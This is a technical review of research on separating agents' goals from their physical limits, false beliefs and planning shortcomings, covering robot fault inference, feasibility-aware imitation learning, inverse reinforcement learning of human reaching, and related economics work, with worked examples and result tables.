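This problem arises in practice when robots work together. A worn motor may leave a robot unable to bend one joint fully or turn it at normal speed, and its partner may not know. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a helper robot could discover such a fault by watching. The helper first watches the faulty robot carry an object with another robot, the demonstrator. It then takes the demonstrator's place and must help carry the object around new obstacles.

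Earlier systems estimated coarser abilities, such as how high a person can reach or how much she can lift. Limits on single joints are harder to detect. If the faulty robot never bends its elbow past a certain angle, the joint may be stuck, or the task may not have required it to bend further. The demonstrator can also hide the fault by doing more of the work, so the object still travels smoothly to its goal.

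Ye and colleagues deal with this by treating the demonstrator's behaviour as evidence too. They begin with a list of candidate capabilities. For each candidate c, they predict how the two robots would behave if c were true, then check the prediction against what both of them did. The prediction uses the Boltzmann model twice. The faulty robot P chooses among the actions that c allows, and favours those that work well with what the demonstrator D will probably do. The demonstrator favours actions that work well with what P will probably do. Since each depends on the other, the algorithm starts with both choosing at random and updates them in turn. The belief in each candidate is then

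b(c) ∝ p(c) × Σ p(τ) Π P(a_D | s, c, τ) P(a_P | s, c, τ)

where p(c) is the candidate's probability before any observation, a_D and a_P are the actions of the two robots, and s is the state. The product runs over every observed step. The sum runs over possible values of τ, which describes how noisily the robots choose and plays the part of 1/β in the earlier formula.

An example shows what the demonstrator's actions add. Suppose two robots carry a beam past five points, and at each point the pair scores 2 if exactly one of them steps sideways and 0 otherwise, with τ equal to 1. The observer sees the demonstrator step sideways all five times while its partner goes straight on. If the partner can step sideways, neither robot has any reason to leave it to the other, and the model has each of them step sideways half the time. If the partner cannot, the demonstrator should step sideways with probability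 e² / (e² + 1), or about 88%.

| Evidence used | Probability if the partner is able | Probability if it is unable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's actions | 0.5⁵ = 0.031 | 1 | 32 |
| Both robots' actions | 0.25⁵ = 0.00098 | 0.88⁵ = 0.53 | about 540 |

An observer who initially put the probability of a fault at 1% would raise it to 24% after watching the partner alone, and to about 85% after watching both. If the task had only required moving the beam straight ahead, the two hypotheses would have predicted nearly the same behaviour, and the observer would have learned very little from five more steps. Ye and colleagues therefore chose demonstrations that required a range of movements.

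The argument works only if the demonstrator knows about the fault and adjusts to it, which the model assumes. A demonstrator that always stepped sideways first, whatever its partner could do, would produce the same record with a healthy robot as with a faulty one.

### Results on new tasks

Ye and colleagues ran the test in three simulated settings. In the simplest, two agents push the ends of a rod across a flat surface, and one of them can push only within one of 2,665 possible ranges of directions. In the next, two fixed robot arms carry a beam, and one arm may have up to two of 18 possible joint restrictions, which gives 172 candidates. In the hardest, the arms stand on moving bases, and there are 475 combinations of arm and base limits. Computing the formula exactly for every candidate would take too long, so they trained neural networks to approximate it. In the two arm settings, a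 separate check also removes any candidate that forbids a movement the faulty robot has already made. The check can't draw on movements the robot hasn't made, because it may have been able to make them.

They measured error as the share of entries that were wrong in the inferred description of the robot's limits:

| Setting | Demonstrations | Partner's actions only | Both robots' actions |
|---|---|---|---|
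| Rod | 1 | 0.104 | 0.058 |
| Rod | 8 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Fixed arms | 1 | 0.068 | 0.031 |
| Fixed arms | 8 | 0.043 | 0.019 |
| Mobile arms | 1 | 0.201 | 0.190 |
| Mobile arms | 8 | 0.042 | 0.009 |

Using the demonstrator's actions roughly halved the error for the fixed arms. For the rod, it helped only when there were few demonstrations, because eight were enough to find the limits from the partner alone. An earlier method, which compares whole paths and doesn't use the robots' actions, had an error of 0.074 for the fixed arms regardless of the number of demonstrations. Only four of the 54 entries in the three test cases were real restrictions, so assuming that the robot had no restrictions would have given the same error.

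The helper then used the inferred limits to plan. It considered many possible sequences of its own movements, predicted how its partner would respond within those limits, and chose the best sequence that the partner could follow. The success rates on the new tasks were:

| What the helper had to go on | Rod | Fixed arms | Mobile arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True limits | 96.3% | 88.9% | 70.4% |
| Limits inferred from both robots | 92.6% | 85.2% | 63.0% |
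| Limits inferred by the earlier method | 55.6% | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| No information about the partner | 51.9% | 0% | 25.9% |
| Copying the demonstrator | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 27 trials, so using the inferred limits instead of the true ones led to only one fewer success in each of the first two settings and two fewer in the third. Most of the helper's failures with the mobile arms would have happened even with perfect knowledge of the partner. Copying worked in some of the tasks without obstacles, with success rates of 22% to 67%, but it never worked when the route had to change.

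Because the helper stored the limits as facts about its partner, it did not have to obey them itself. If it had absorbed them as a constraint, it would have avoided the same movements as its partner.

These results depend on strong assumptions, which Ye and colleagues made deliberately to isolate the problem. The helper knows the goal of every demonstration and the physics of the task, and the true capability is on its list. It also knows how both robots choose, and the simulated robots followed the same behavioural model that it used to interpret them. Some of these assumptions would be wrong for real robots, and even more so for people. Knowing the goal is especially important. If the faulty robot kept its end of the beam low to protect a fragile load, a helper that knew only the destination could mistake this precaution for a stiff joint.

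### When the learner has a different body

The learner also has limits. A person can flick her wrist faster than many robot arms can turn, and a robot that tries to copy her may miss the target or fall over. *Feasibility-aware imitation* estimates which parts of a demonstration the robot could reproduce and gives the rest less weight.

Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2025) introduced FABCO for this purpose in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface*. The demonstrator does the task herself, holding a gripper shaped like the robot's hand. Beforehand, the robot moves randomly for about two and a half hours, and the method learns two models from these movements. An inverse model takes two successive positions and predicts the command that would move the robot from the first to the second. A forward model takes a position and a command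 and predicts where the robot would end up. To test a demonstrated movement, the method uses the inverse model to predict the command and the forward model to predict the resulting position. If the robot could have made the movement, that position should match the one the person reached.

A later version, in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, by Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), calculates a score for each component of the hand's position and angle:

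f = exp(−|p̃ − p| / σ)

Here p is the value the person demonstrated, p̃ is the value the models predict for the robot, and σ sets how strict the score is. A perfect match scores 1, and an error equal to σ scores about 0.37. The overall score for each moment is the average of six component scores, three for position and three for angle.

The method uses the score to show the demonstrator where her movement went beyond the robot's limits, by colouring the path on a screen afterwards, making the handle vibrate while she moves, or both. It also discards every moment that scores below 0.7, and the whole demonstration if too many in a row do. Because the score is an average, this filter can miss movements that the robot can't fully match. A movement that the robot could match in five components but not at all in the sixth would score 5/6, or about 0.83, and stay in the data.

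Fifteen people demonstrated how to move a peg past an obstacle into a vial and how to trace a circle on a table. The robot's success rates after learning from them were:

| Feedback to the demonstrator | Peg | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.7% |
| Screen | 78% | 60% |
| Vibration | 66% | 80% |
| Screen and vibration | 90% | 88% |

Some of this improvement may come from practice, since everyone did the session without feedback first. The robots in the top row also learned without the filter, so the comparison combines two changes. A separate test of the filter used only demonstrations made with both kinds of feedback. With the first half of these, the filter raised success from 32% to 76% on the peg and from 36% to 64% on the circle. With the full set it made almost no difference, presumably because people had learned to stay within the robot's limits by the later demonstrations,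 leaving little to remove.

This helps the robot but makes it harder to infer what the demonstrators were trying to do. A person who slows down because the handle vibrates has adapted to the robot's limit rather than her own. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that learned from her later demonstrations, without data on the vibration, could infer that she prefers to move slowly. A faster robot using the learned reward would then also move slowly.

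### Three ways to estimate the learner's limits

Learned models of a robot's movement take time to train, and they are hard to build for machines that have to keep their balance. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FeasibleCap*, avoid them by using the manufacturer's description of the robot's arm. Their system, which runs on a phone attached to the gripper, calls a hand position feasible if three conditions hold:

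1. Some arrangement of the robot's joints would put its hand there.
2. No joint would have to turn faster than its maximum speed.
3. The arm would not collide with itself.

When people received warnings from the phone, a real robot arm could replay all 10 of their demonstrations of putting a block in a bin, compared with 8 of 10 without warnings. When they tossed the block into the bin, the arm could replay 6 of 10 demonstrations with warnings and 2 of 10 without. The four failures with warnings came at release, when a toss needs a flick of the wrist that ends before the person can react to a warning.

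Such a score measures how much of a movement a robot can reproduce, and a robot can often reach the goal without reproducing the movement exactly. The samples are small, but in the unguided demonstrations of putting the block in the bin, 83% of the recorded moments broke at least one of the three conditions, yet the arm completed the task in 8 of 10 replays. A method that discards infeasible movements may therefore lose good evidence about the goal. The fast toss shows that the person wants the block in the bin, and a slow robot with a long enough reach could place it there.

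Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, use neither a learned model of the robot's dynamics nor a manufacturer's description. They reason that whatever the robot has already done must be possible for it. As the robot practises, a neural network learns to compress and reconstruct the movements it makes. The network reconstructs familiar movements well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error e on a demonstrated movement indicates how far that movement lies outside the robot's experience. The movement then receives the weight

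f = (e_high − e) / (e_high − e_low), limited to the range from 0 to 1

where e_low and e_high are thresholds. The robot earns reward for moving in ways that a second network cannot tell apart from the demonstrations, and movements with low weights count for less in training that network.

In a simple test with a moving point, the demonstrations showed the same path at two speeds, one too fast for the learner. Early in training, the feasible movements had an average weight of 0.14, because the learner had not yet tried most of them. By the end, their average weight was 0.92, compared with 0.14 for the infeasible ones. The learner therefore starts with the same difficulty as an outside observer in telling what an agent cannot do from what it has not done, but it can reduce this difficulty by practising. Some of the increase in weight probably comes from the design, since Takebayashi and colleagues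 base the thresholds on the errors for the demonstrations and relax them during training.

They also recorded people reaching for and picking up an object, including some fast or steeply tilted movements, and used the recordings to train a four-legged robot with a gripper. On the real robot, the policy succeeded in 70% to 80% of trials, depending on where the object was. Two methods that did not estimate feasibility succeeded in 10% to 30%, though with only ten trials for each position.

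All three systems estimate the learner's limits rather than the demonstrator's. A robot with a long arm could reproduce everything the person in the kitchen did, so every demonstration would be scored as feasible and the robot would still fetch the low cup. The score would be useful if a tall person taught a short robot, because it would flag the reach to the high shelf. As machines become stronger and faster than the people they learn from, more demonstrations will pass such a test, and the demonstrators' limits will remain in the data.

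### What human reaching seems to minimise

When a person reaches for something, her arm could follow countless paths, but people reach in very similar ways. Movement researchers often explain this by supposing that the nervous system minimises some cost function. Inverse reinforcement learning can estimate that function from recordings of people's movements, but the estimate could describe what people want or how their arms work.

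Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used recordings of people who pointed at a vertical bar from five starting postures, moving only the shoulder and elbow. They considered seven candidate costs: the speed of the hand, energy, the arm's kinetic energy, joint speed, joint acceleration, joint torque (the turning force at each joint), and how quickly the torque changes. The total cost is a weighted sum,

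cost = Σ w(phase, j) Φ(phase, j)

where Φ is the amount of candidate cost j in one phase of the movement and w is its weight. The algorithm adjusts the weights until the cheapest movement, according to a two-joint model of the arm, resembles what the person did.

With one set of weights for the whole movement, the predicted joint angles were off by 10.4° on average. The error fell to 6.4° with separate weights for six phases, and to 5.6° with eight. More phases will almost always improve the fit, since eight phases have 56 weights to adjust instead of seven. But the error was still only about 8° on movements the algorithm had not seen, including those of another person. These tests used recordings of only two people.

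A follow-up, *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026), used 15 people and compared cost functions of increasing generality. The averages below are the means of the errors for the five postures:

| Cost function | Number fitted | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each person and posture | 75 | 9.7° |
| Separate for each person | 15 | 12.5° |
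| The same for everyone | 1 | 12.5° |
| Fixed weights from an earlier study | | 15.7° |

Mehrdad and colleagues report that the shared cost function reduced the error by more than 27% compared with the earlier weights, but this figure seems to rest on a mistake. They give the same overall error, 11.17°, for both the shared cost function and the one for each person, and it does not match the errors they give for the separate postures. It equals the error for the fifth posture in the most specific test, so they may have copied the wrong row. The posture errors imply a reduction of about 20%, which still favours weights that vary over time.

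In every version, the dominant term was a penalty on joint acceleration, with the heaviest weights near the start and end of the movement. This may reflect a preference for smooth movement, but the weights also have to account for anything the model of the arm leaves out. The model includes the arm's length, mass and joint limits, but it treats the joints as motors whose torque can change instantly, whereas real muscles take time to build up force. The penalty on acceleration may imitate this delay, in which case it would be an absorbed constraint rather than a preference.

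The slowing near the target has a similar explanation. Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that people slow down to aim more accurately. If they are right, the slowing serves a real goal, but it is still a feasibility-driven adaptation by this report's definition, because a person with a perfectly steady arm could be just as accurate without slowing down.

The differences between the rows of the table also suggest that the weights reflect mechanics. A person who wants to touch the bar presumably wants the same thing however her arm is bent at the start, but the error rose by nearly three degrees when each person's five postures had to share one set of weights. Requiring all 15 people to share a single set added almost nothing. If the weights described personal aims, we would expect them to differ more between people than between postures. Part of the first increase comes from having fewer weights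 to adjust, but going from 15 sets to one also removes many weights and barely raised the error. The weights could still reflect aims that everyone shared, since all the participants had followed the same instructions.

Weights that vary within a movement are even harder to interpret as goals. In the follow-up, they can change as often as every two time steps. A cost function this flexible comes close to Armstrong and Mindermann's perfect maximiser, which fits any behaviour. The success of the shared weights shows that the algorithm found a real regularity rather than just memorising individual movements. But that regularity could reflect how human arms work as easily as what people want, and whether a dislike of effort should count as part of a person's goal is a separate question.

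A robot that works beside people can predict where their hands will go without separating their goals from the limits of their muscles, because the two always occur together in a person. The distinction matters for humanoid robots, in which Mehrdad and colleagues also hope to use such costs. If the weight on acceleration reflects slow muscles, a robot with fast motors would limit its acceleration unnecessarily.

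## Inferring what the agent believed and how it planned

A person may be physically able to do what she wants and still go about it badly, because she is wrong about what her actions will do or because she stops planning too early. An observer can measure her reach or the height of a shelf, but he usually has to infer her beliefs and plans from her behaviour, which is also his main evidence about her goals.

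### A driver who misjudges the steering

Suppose the woman who walks to the café hires a van and wants to pull out by one metre to pass a parked car. In her own car, each degree she turned the steering wheel would move her 0.1 metres sideways by the time she reached the parked car, so she turns the wheel 10 degrees. The van responds twice as sharply, so it moves two metres and crosses the centre line.

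A driver who doesn't know how her van steers may swerve two metres when she means to swerve one. An algorithm that assumes she understands the van will infer that she wanted to move two metres. After enough such swerves, it may learn a reward for driving on the wrong side of the road. The extra metre is a feasibility-driven adaptation, since it would disappear if she knew how the van steered.

If the driver wants to move the van g metres and expects it to move k metres per degree, she turns the wheel g/k degrees. A turn of 10 degrees could therefore mean that she wants to move one metre and k is 0.1, or that she wants to move two metres and k is 0.2. But suppose an instructor had already asked her to move the van 0.5 metres and then 2 metres in an empty car park, and she had turned the wheel 5 degrees and then 20. Because he knew her goal both times, he can work out that k is 0.1. When she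 turns the wheel 10 degrees on the road, he can infer that she wants to move one metre. If the van actually moves 0.2 metres per degree, a computer that controlled the steering could then turn the wheel only 5 degrees to move the van the distance she wanted.

### Fitting beliefs on tasks with known goals

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built an algorithm that does this for sequences of actions. They assume that a person acts almost optimally according to her own beliefs about the dynamics, however wrong those are. Her choices follow the Boltzmann model, and the value she places on an action is

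Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ], where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability she gives to ending up in state s′, which may differ from the real probability. The algorithm is given the reward R for each of several training tasks and searches for the single T that makes her actions across all of them most probable. Methods for learning real dynamics can record what happened after each action, but this algorithm has to infer what she expected to happen.

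Training on only one task can lead the algorithm to infer an absurd belief. If the woman had only ever parked in one bay, it could infer that she believed every turn of the wheel would take her straight into it. That belief would not explain how she drives to other places, so Reddy and colleagues use several tasks. They also try assuming that she expects each action to have the real effect of some available action, as when someone confuses left and right.

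They first tested the algorithm on simulated people. In a grid of 49 squares, one simulated user had the four direction buttons mixed up, so pressing "left" might move him down. Ordinary IRL could recover rewards from his behaviour only after the algorithm had learned his beliefs from other tasks. Learning the rewards and beliefs together worked better than a random policy, but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm can in principle work without known rewards, but that the correct beliefs are then usually too hard to find.

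An appendix to *Where Do You Think You're Going?* describes a case closer to that of the van. A simulated user steered a point towards a target as if the point had no inertia, so it kept overshooting. The algorithm correctly inferred that the user expected the point to stop as soon as the user stopped pushing.

### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on 12 volunteers playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as nine tasks with known rewards. After 9 to 18 practice attempts, each person played 45 times with assistance and 45 times without, in an order that varied between people. The assistance used the learned beliefs to work out where the player expected each action to take the craft, then chose the action whose actual effect would be closest to what the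 player expected.

Some people played with assistance first, so the model used to help each player came from the unassisted play of earlier participants. Reddy and colleagues later checked that each player's own unassisted play led to the same model. The beliefs that best explained people's play were that the game ran more slowly than it did and that its forces were weaker. This fits how they often crashed into the ground, as if they underestimated gravity.

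With assistance, people landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were highly significant (p < 0.0001). They also rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
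| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The last row is the most striking because players felt that the game did what they intended more often with the assistance, even though the assistance frequently replaced the action they had chosen.

Reddy and colleagues can't observe players' true beliefs, so they take the success of the assistance as a reason for confidence in the beliefs they inferred. This is fairly weak evidence, because the assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft is easier for anyone to land, including someone who understands the physics perfectly but reacts slowly. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too demanding. Which explanation is right makes little difference when helping someone land.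 Telling players how fast the game really ran would help distinguish the explanations, since it can correct a false belief but not slow reactions.

The method also assumes that beliefs stay the same while it learns them. Without assistance, people tended to disagree that they had improved over time, so the assumption may have been reasonable here. But the woman in the van would probably steer better after a few bends, and an algorithm that still relied on her mistakes in the car park would then under-steer for her.

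### Inferring a goal from a failed plan

Someone can also understand her surroundings perfectly but fail because she doesn't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a maze with locked doors, three coloured gems and several keys that each open only one door. An agent that wants the blue gem picks up a key and uses it on the first door in its way. A second door blocks the path beyond, and the agent can no longer reach the gem because it needed two other keys to get through.

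An algorithm that assumes good planning will count this mistake as evidence against the blue gem, because an agent that wanted it would have saved the key. Suppose the three gems are equally likely at first, and an agent that wants either of the other two would open this door 5% of the time. If every agent plans well, and one that wants the blue gem would open the door by a slip 1% of the time, the probability that the agent wants the blue gem falls from 33% to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05 + 0.05), or about 9%. If instead 40% of agents are short-sighted, and a short-sighted agent that wants the blue gem would open the door 90% of the time, then agents that want the blue gem open it with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.366. The probability that the agent wants the blue gem then rises to about 79%.

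Tan and colleagues replace these invented numbers with a model of planning:

1. The agent has a goal and searches for a way to reach it, but examines only a limited number of possible states. The limit varies at random, and with their usual settings it averages 38.
2. The agent follows the resulting partial plan towards a state that looked promising.
3. When the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, the agent searches again.

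In the planning model, the agent's search for a plan is noisy, but it carries out its plans without error. If it turns round and walks back, it has therefore usually formed a new plan. This makes turning back more informative about its goal than in the Boltzmann model, where each action is a fresh noisy choice and turning back may just be a mistake.

The algorithm, sequential inverse plan search, keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. With each new observation, it extends the plans that have run out and gives less weight to guesses that no longer match the agent's behaviour. It never has to solve the whole problem for every possible goal. In the maze, the goal was still uncertain under the algorithm's estimates when the agent picked up the key. The algorithm ruled out the red gem when the agent walked past the door to it, and identified the blue gem as the goal when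 the agent opened the wrong door.

Tan and colleagues compared the algorithm with Bayesian IRL, which uses the Boltzmann model and updates its beliefs about the goal by Bayes' rule. They also tested a version of Bayesian IRL that saw all the recorded behaviour in advance, so that it could concentrate its calculations on the right states. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first, after a quarter and after three quarters of the agent's actions:

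| Task | Possible goals | Inverse plan search | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 53%, 67% | 33%, 92% | 42%, 86% |
| Keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 74% | 33%, 33% | 44%, 80% |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 78%, 91% | 42%, 56% | 73%, 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 65%, 87% | 5%, 5% | 94%, 100% |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than chance on two of the tasks, mainly because it could not finish its calculations. In the maze it needed 3,326 seconds before the first observation, while inverse plan search needed about 3. These figures are therefore better evidence that the new method is practical than that its model of planning is right. With advance access, Bayesian IRL was ahead on all four tasks by the three-quarter point, even though the mistakes in the data came from Tan and colleagues' own model of the agent.

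A small study gives the model stronger support. Eight people watched ten attempts in the maze, six of them flawed or failed, and judged which gem the agent wanted. The algorithm's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with their judgments, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with advance access. When five other people did the tasks themselves, the algorithm ranked their goal first in 79% of maze cases and 73% of spelling cases, again after three quarters of their actions.

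The algorithm must be given the layout of the environment and a list of possible goals that includes the true one. It also assumes that the agent searches for ways to reach its goal rather than avoid it. This rules out the opposite preferences, which could also explain the agent's behaviour.

### Learning the biases from data

In the methods described so far, the researcher chooses which kind of mistake to look for, and that choice may be wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. She made the common error of underestimating the work. An algorithm that looks only for a tendency to favour immediate rewards might instead infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and could then delete the paper so that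 she can write it again.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner from data instead. They trained a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Once the network imitates a person's planning, the algorithm can hold the network's weights fixed and adjust the reward until the network reproduces what that person did on a new map.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a person's planner and rewards cannot both be inferred from behaviour without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They admit that this is a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different tasks. It is also not enough, because a person who consistently minimised the opposite reward would behave identically. They therefore tried two additions. In one version, the algorithm is given the person's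 reward in some of the tasks and learns her planner from those, much as Reddy and colleagues' method does. In the other, it is given none of the rewards, but the researchers assume that she is close to optimal, so they push the network towards optimal planning while it learns the planner and the rewards together.

The experiments used simulated agents that moved around a grid with different biases. Some gave in to small rewards on the way to large ones, some took a long detour to avoid the temptation, some misjudged the chance of slipping, and some saw only nearby rewards. Learning the planner gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned inaccurately, and its errors far outweighed this gain. Even when some of the rewards were known, an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the agent did better than the learned planner. Assuming that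 the agent was close to optimal made the method work for a wider range of biases, but the network's errors again outweighed this benefit.

The size of this loss depends on how well a network can imitate planning, so a better network might change the balance, but one of the two assumptions would still be necessary. Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least for the foreseeable future, algorithms should combine data with what psychologists already know about biases. Reddy and colleagues' method is one such compromise. It learns a person's beliefs from data but assumes that false beliefs are her only systematic mistake, and in continuous tasks it describes her beliefs with at most seven numbers.

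### When mistakes are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that the best demonstrator is often one who makes mistakes, if the observer knows what kind of mistakes to expect.

Suppose the woman is walking to the station to catch a train that is worth 10 to her. She passes a bakery where queuing is worth −2 to her and would make her miss the train. An observer thinks it equally likely that a bun is worth 1 or 5 to her. If she plans ahead, she walks past in both cases, so he learns nothing about the bun's value. If she thinks only about the next few minutes, she walks past when the bun is worth 1 and stops when it is worth 5. An observer who knows that she is short-sighted can therefore tell what the bun is worth to her.

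If she stops and he wrongly assumes that she plans ahead, he will probably conclude that she doesn't care about the train. He then has a false idea of what matters to her most, drawn from the same mistake that let the other observer learn the value of the bun.

Random errors can help for a similar reason. How often the woman takes the road to the café by mistake shows how strongly she prefers the park. Chan and colleagues prove that such noisy choices can be arbitrarily more informative than perfect ones.

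To study biases more generally, they altered Bellman's equation one part at a time. For example, they changed the transition probabilities to represent optimism and the discount factor to represent short-sightedness. They then simulated agents with each bias in 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 64 candidate reward functions. An algorithm that knew the exact bias updated its beliefs about the reward after watching 3, 15 or 30 steps. They scored the algorithm by −log P(θ), where P(θ) is the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower scores were better.

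After 30 steps, the algorithm had learned more from a biased agent than from a perfectly rational one for at least one strength of every bias, except a distorted response to the size of gains and losses. With each bias at its best strength, optimism helped most, followed by a false sense of how predictable outcomes were, then random errors. The results were similar in a more structured grid, and short-sightedness also helped in a driving simulation.

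These results show that biases can make the reward easier to infer, but not that they usually do. Chan and colleagues compared the rational agent with the best setting of each bias, and many settings, especially extreme ones, made the reward harder to infer. They also used only simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward and so there is nothing to check the inferred reward against.

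When Chan and colleagues' algorithm treated a systematically biased agent as one that made only random errors, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. It did better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it had the strength wrong. This is encouraging for methods that assume the kind of bias and estimate only its strength, although Skalse and Abate's worst cases show that a nearly correct model does not guarantee accurate conclusions.

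### How economists separate beliefs from preferences

Economists have faced the same problem for decades. Their models contain three unknowns: the person's rewards, her beliefs about the dynamics, and her discount factor. Rawat and Rust explain that her choices cannot determine all three because there are too many unknown numbers. With 10 states and two actions, her policy consists of 10 probabilities, one for each state. Her beliefs alone would take 180, nine for each of the 20 combinations of state and action, since the probabilities of the 10 possible next states must add up to 1.

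The usual solution is to assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Economists can then estimate the probabilities from records of what happened and treat them as known. For the woman in the hired van, this assumption would again lead to the conclusion that she wanted to cross the line. Some IRL algorithms learn directly from recorded outcomes without modelling the dynamics. Rawat and Rust point out that these algorithms still make the assumption implicitly, because they treat the outcomes that occurred as the ones the person expected.

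Even if we know a person's beliefs and how she discounts the future, her rewards are still ambiguous. We could set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often she chose it. This would fit her behaviour perfectly, but that reward is the advantage function, which depends on the dynamics. Economists therefore often assume that they know the reward for one action in each state. In a study of people who read fiction in instalments, Lee and others (2026) assumed that giving up on a story was worth zero, which let them infer how much readers valued continuing. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the data perfectly but wrongly predict what people would do in new circumstances.

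In some settings the rewards are easier to know than the beliefs, and economists can use the rewards to infer the beliefs. Anderson and others (2025) studied how professional tennis players decide where to aim each serve. They assumed that a player gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer how each player thought the direction of a serve affected his chances. They argue that players serve less well than they could because these beliefs are distorted. Like Reddy and colleagues, they could infer the beliefs only because they already knew the goal.

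Yao and others (2024) showed that watching experts who plan over different lengths of time can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors. Hoiles and others (2020) modelled people for whom paying attention takes effort, and estimated that effort together with their rewards. But Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational, or on whether their mistakes come from false beliefs or from an inability to find the best plan. The Lunar Lander study also left this second question open.

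### Demonstrators known to fall short

A designer may not know why people make mistakes but have some idea of how much those mistakes cost them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, show how to use this. For each demonstrator k, the designer states a number εₖ, the most reward that she could be losing compared with the best possible behaviour. A reward function r is *feasible* if

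best possible total under r − demonstrator k's total under r ≤ εₖ

for every demonstrator. The method keeps all the reward functions that pass this test. To give the limits a fixed scale, Kim and colleagues require the rewards for all combinations of state and action to be at least zero and to add up to 1.

Suppose two people walk to the café, and the rewards for the park and the road add up to 1. The first person takes the park on 60% of days and the second on 90%. The designer believes that the first loses at most 0.1 a day on average, and the second at most 0.03:

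| Demonstrator | Days through the park | Most she could be losing | Feasible reward for the park |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0.1 | 0.417 to 0.625 |
| Second | 90% | 0.03 | 0.483 to 0.65 |
| Both | | | 0.483 to 0.625 |

The park is the better route under nearly all the values in the last row, and under the others the road is better by at most about 0.03. A system that always took the park would therefore lose very little, although neither demonstrator always took it and the designer had no theory of why they didn't.

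Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time on state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators didn't cover and her limit is tight enough. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 10 pairs and she spends 20% of her time on others, a limit below 0.2/10 = 0.02 is sufficient.

Kim and colleagues also prove two bounds on how badly the true best policy could score under any feasible reward. The first is small when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The second can be small even when no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators make different mistakes and their limits are tight enough to rule out each wrong reward. Kim and colleagues construct cases in which the first bound becomes arbitrarily small but standard methods that model mistakes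 as noise or rank the demonstrators by quality keep a fixed error. Their experimental results, in a grid world and in training language models, agree with the theory, and the new method did better.

The stated limits have to be true. If the park is really worth 0.6, the first person loses 0.08 a day. If the designer had set her limit at 0.01, only values between 0.492 and 0.5125 would fit both demonstrators. That range excludes the true value, but the designer wouldn't notice the error because some values still fit. Limits that are too loose don't exclude the true reward, but they leave more reward functions to choose from. A reward that is the same everywhere always passes the test, so the designer needs another rule for picking a useful one.

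In the kitchen, the person takes the low cup every time. A limit of zero leads to the usual mistaken conclusion that the high cup is worth no more to her than the low one. With a limit of 0.5, the high cup could be worth anything from 0 to 0.75, so the method avoids the mistake but does not determine which cup she prefers. To set the limit accurately, the designer would have to know how much she loses by not having the high cup, which depends on how much she wants it.

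## Changing the situation to tell goals from limits

### The step stool

After 20 low cups in a row, the observer in the kitchen thinks there is a 23% chance that the person wants the high cup but cannot reach it (H2), and a 77% chance that she can reach both and prefers the low one (H1). Now suppose someone lends her a step stool, and she takes the high cup. Under H1 she prefers the low cup by 3 units, so the probability of this choice is 1 / (1 + e³), or about 0.047. Under H2 she prefers the high cup by 1 unit and can now reach it, so the probability is e / (1 + e), or about 0.73. The probability of H2 becomes

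0.23 × 0.73 / (0.23 × 0.73 + 0.77 × 0.047) ≈ 0.82

The observer learned more from one choice with the stool than from 20 choices without it. To reach 82% by repetition alone, he would have needed about 76 low cups in a row, and even then he could have kept H1 plausible by assuming a stronger preference. With the stool, that assumption no longer protects H1. If the preference under H1 were 10 units, H2 would still have a probability of 10% after the 20 low cups, but a single high cup would then raise it above 99.9%, because someone with so strong a preference would take the high cup only about once in 22,000 choices.

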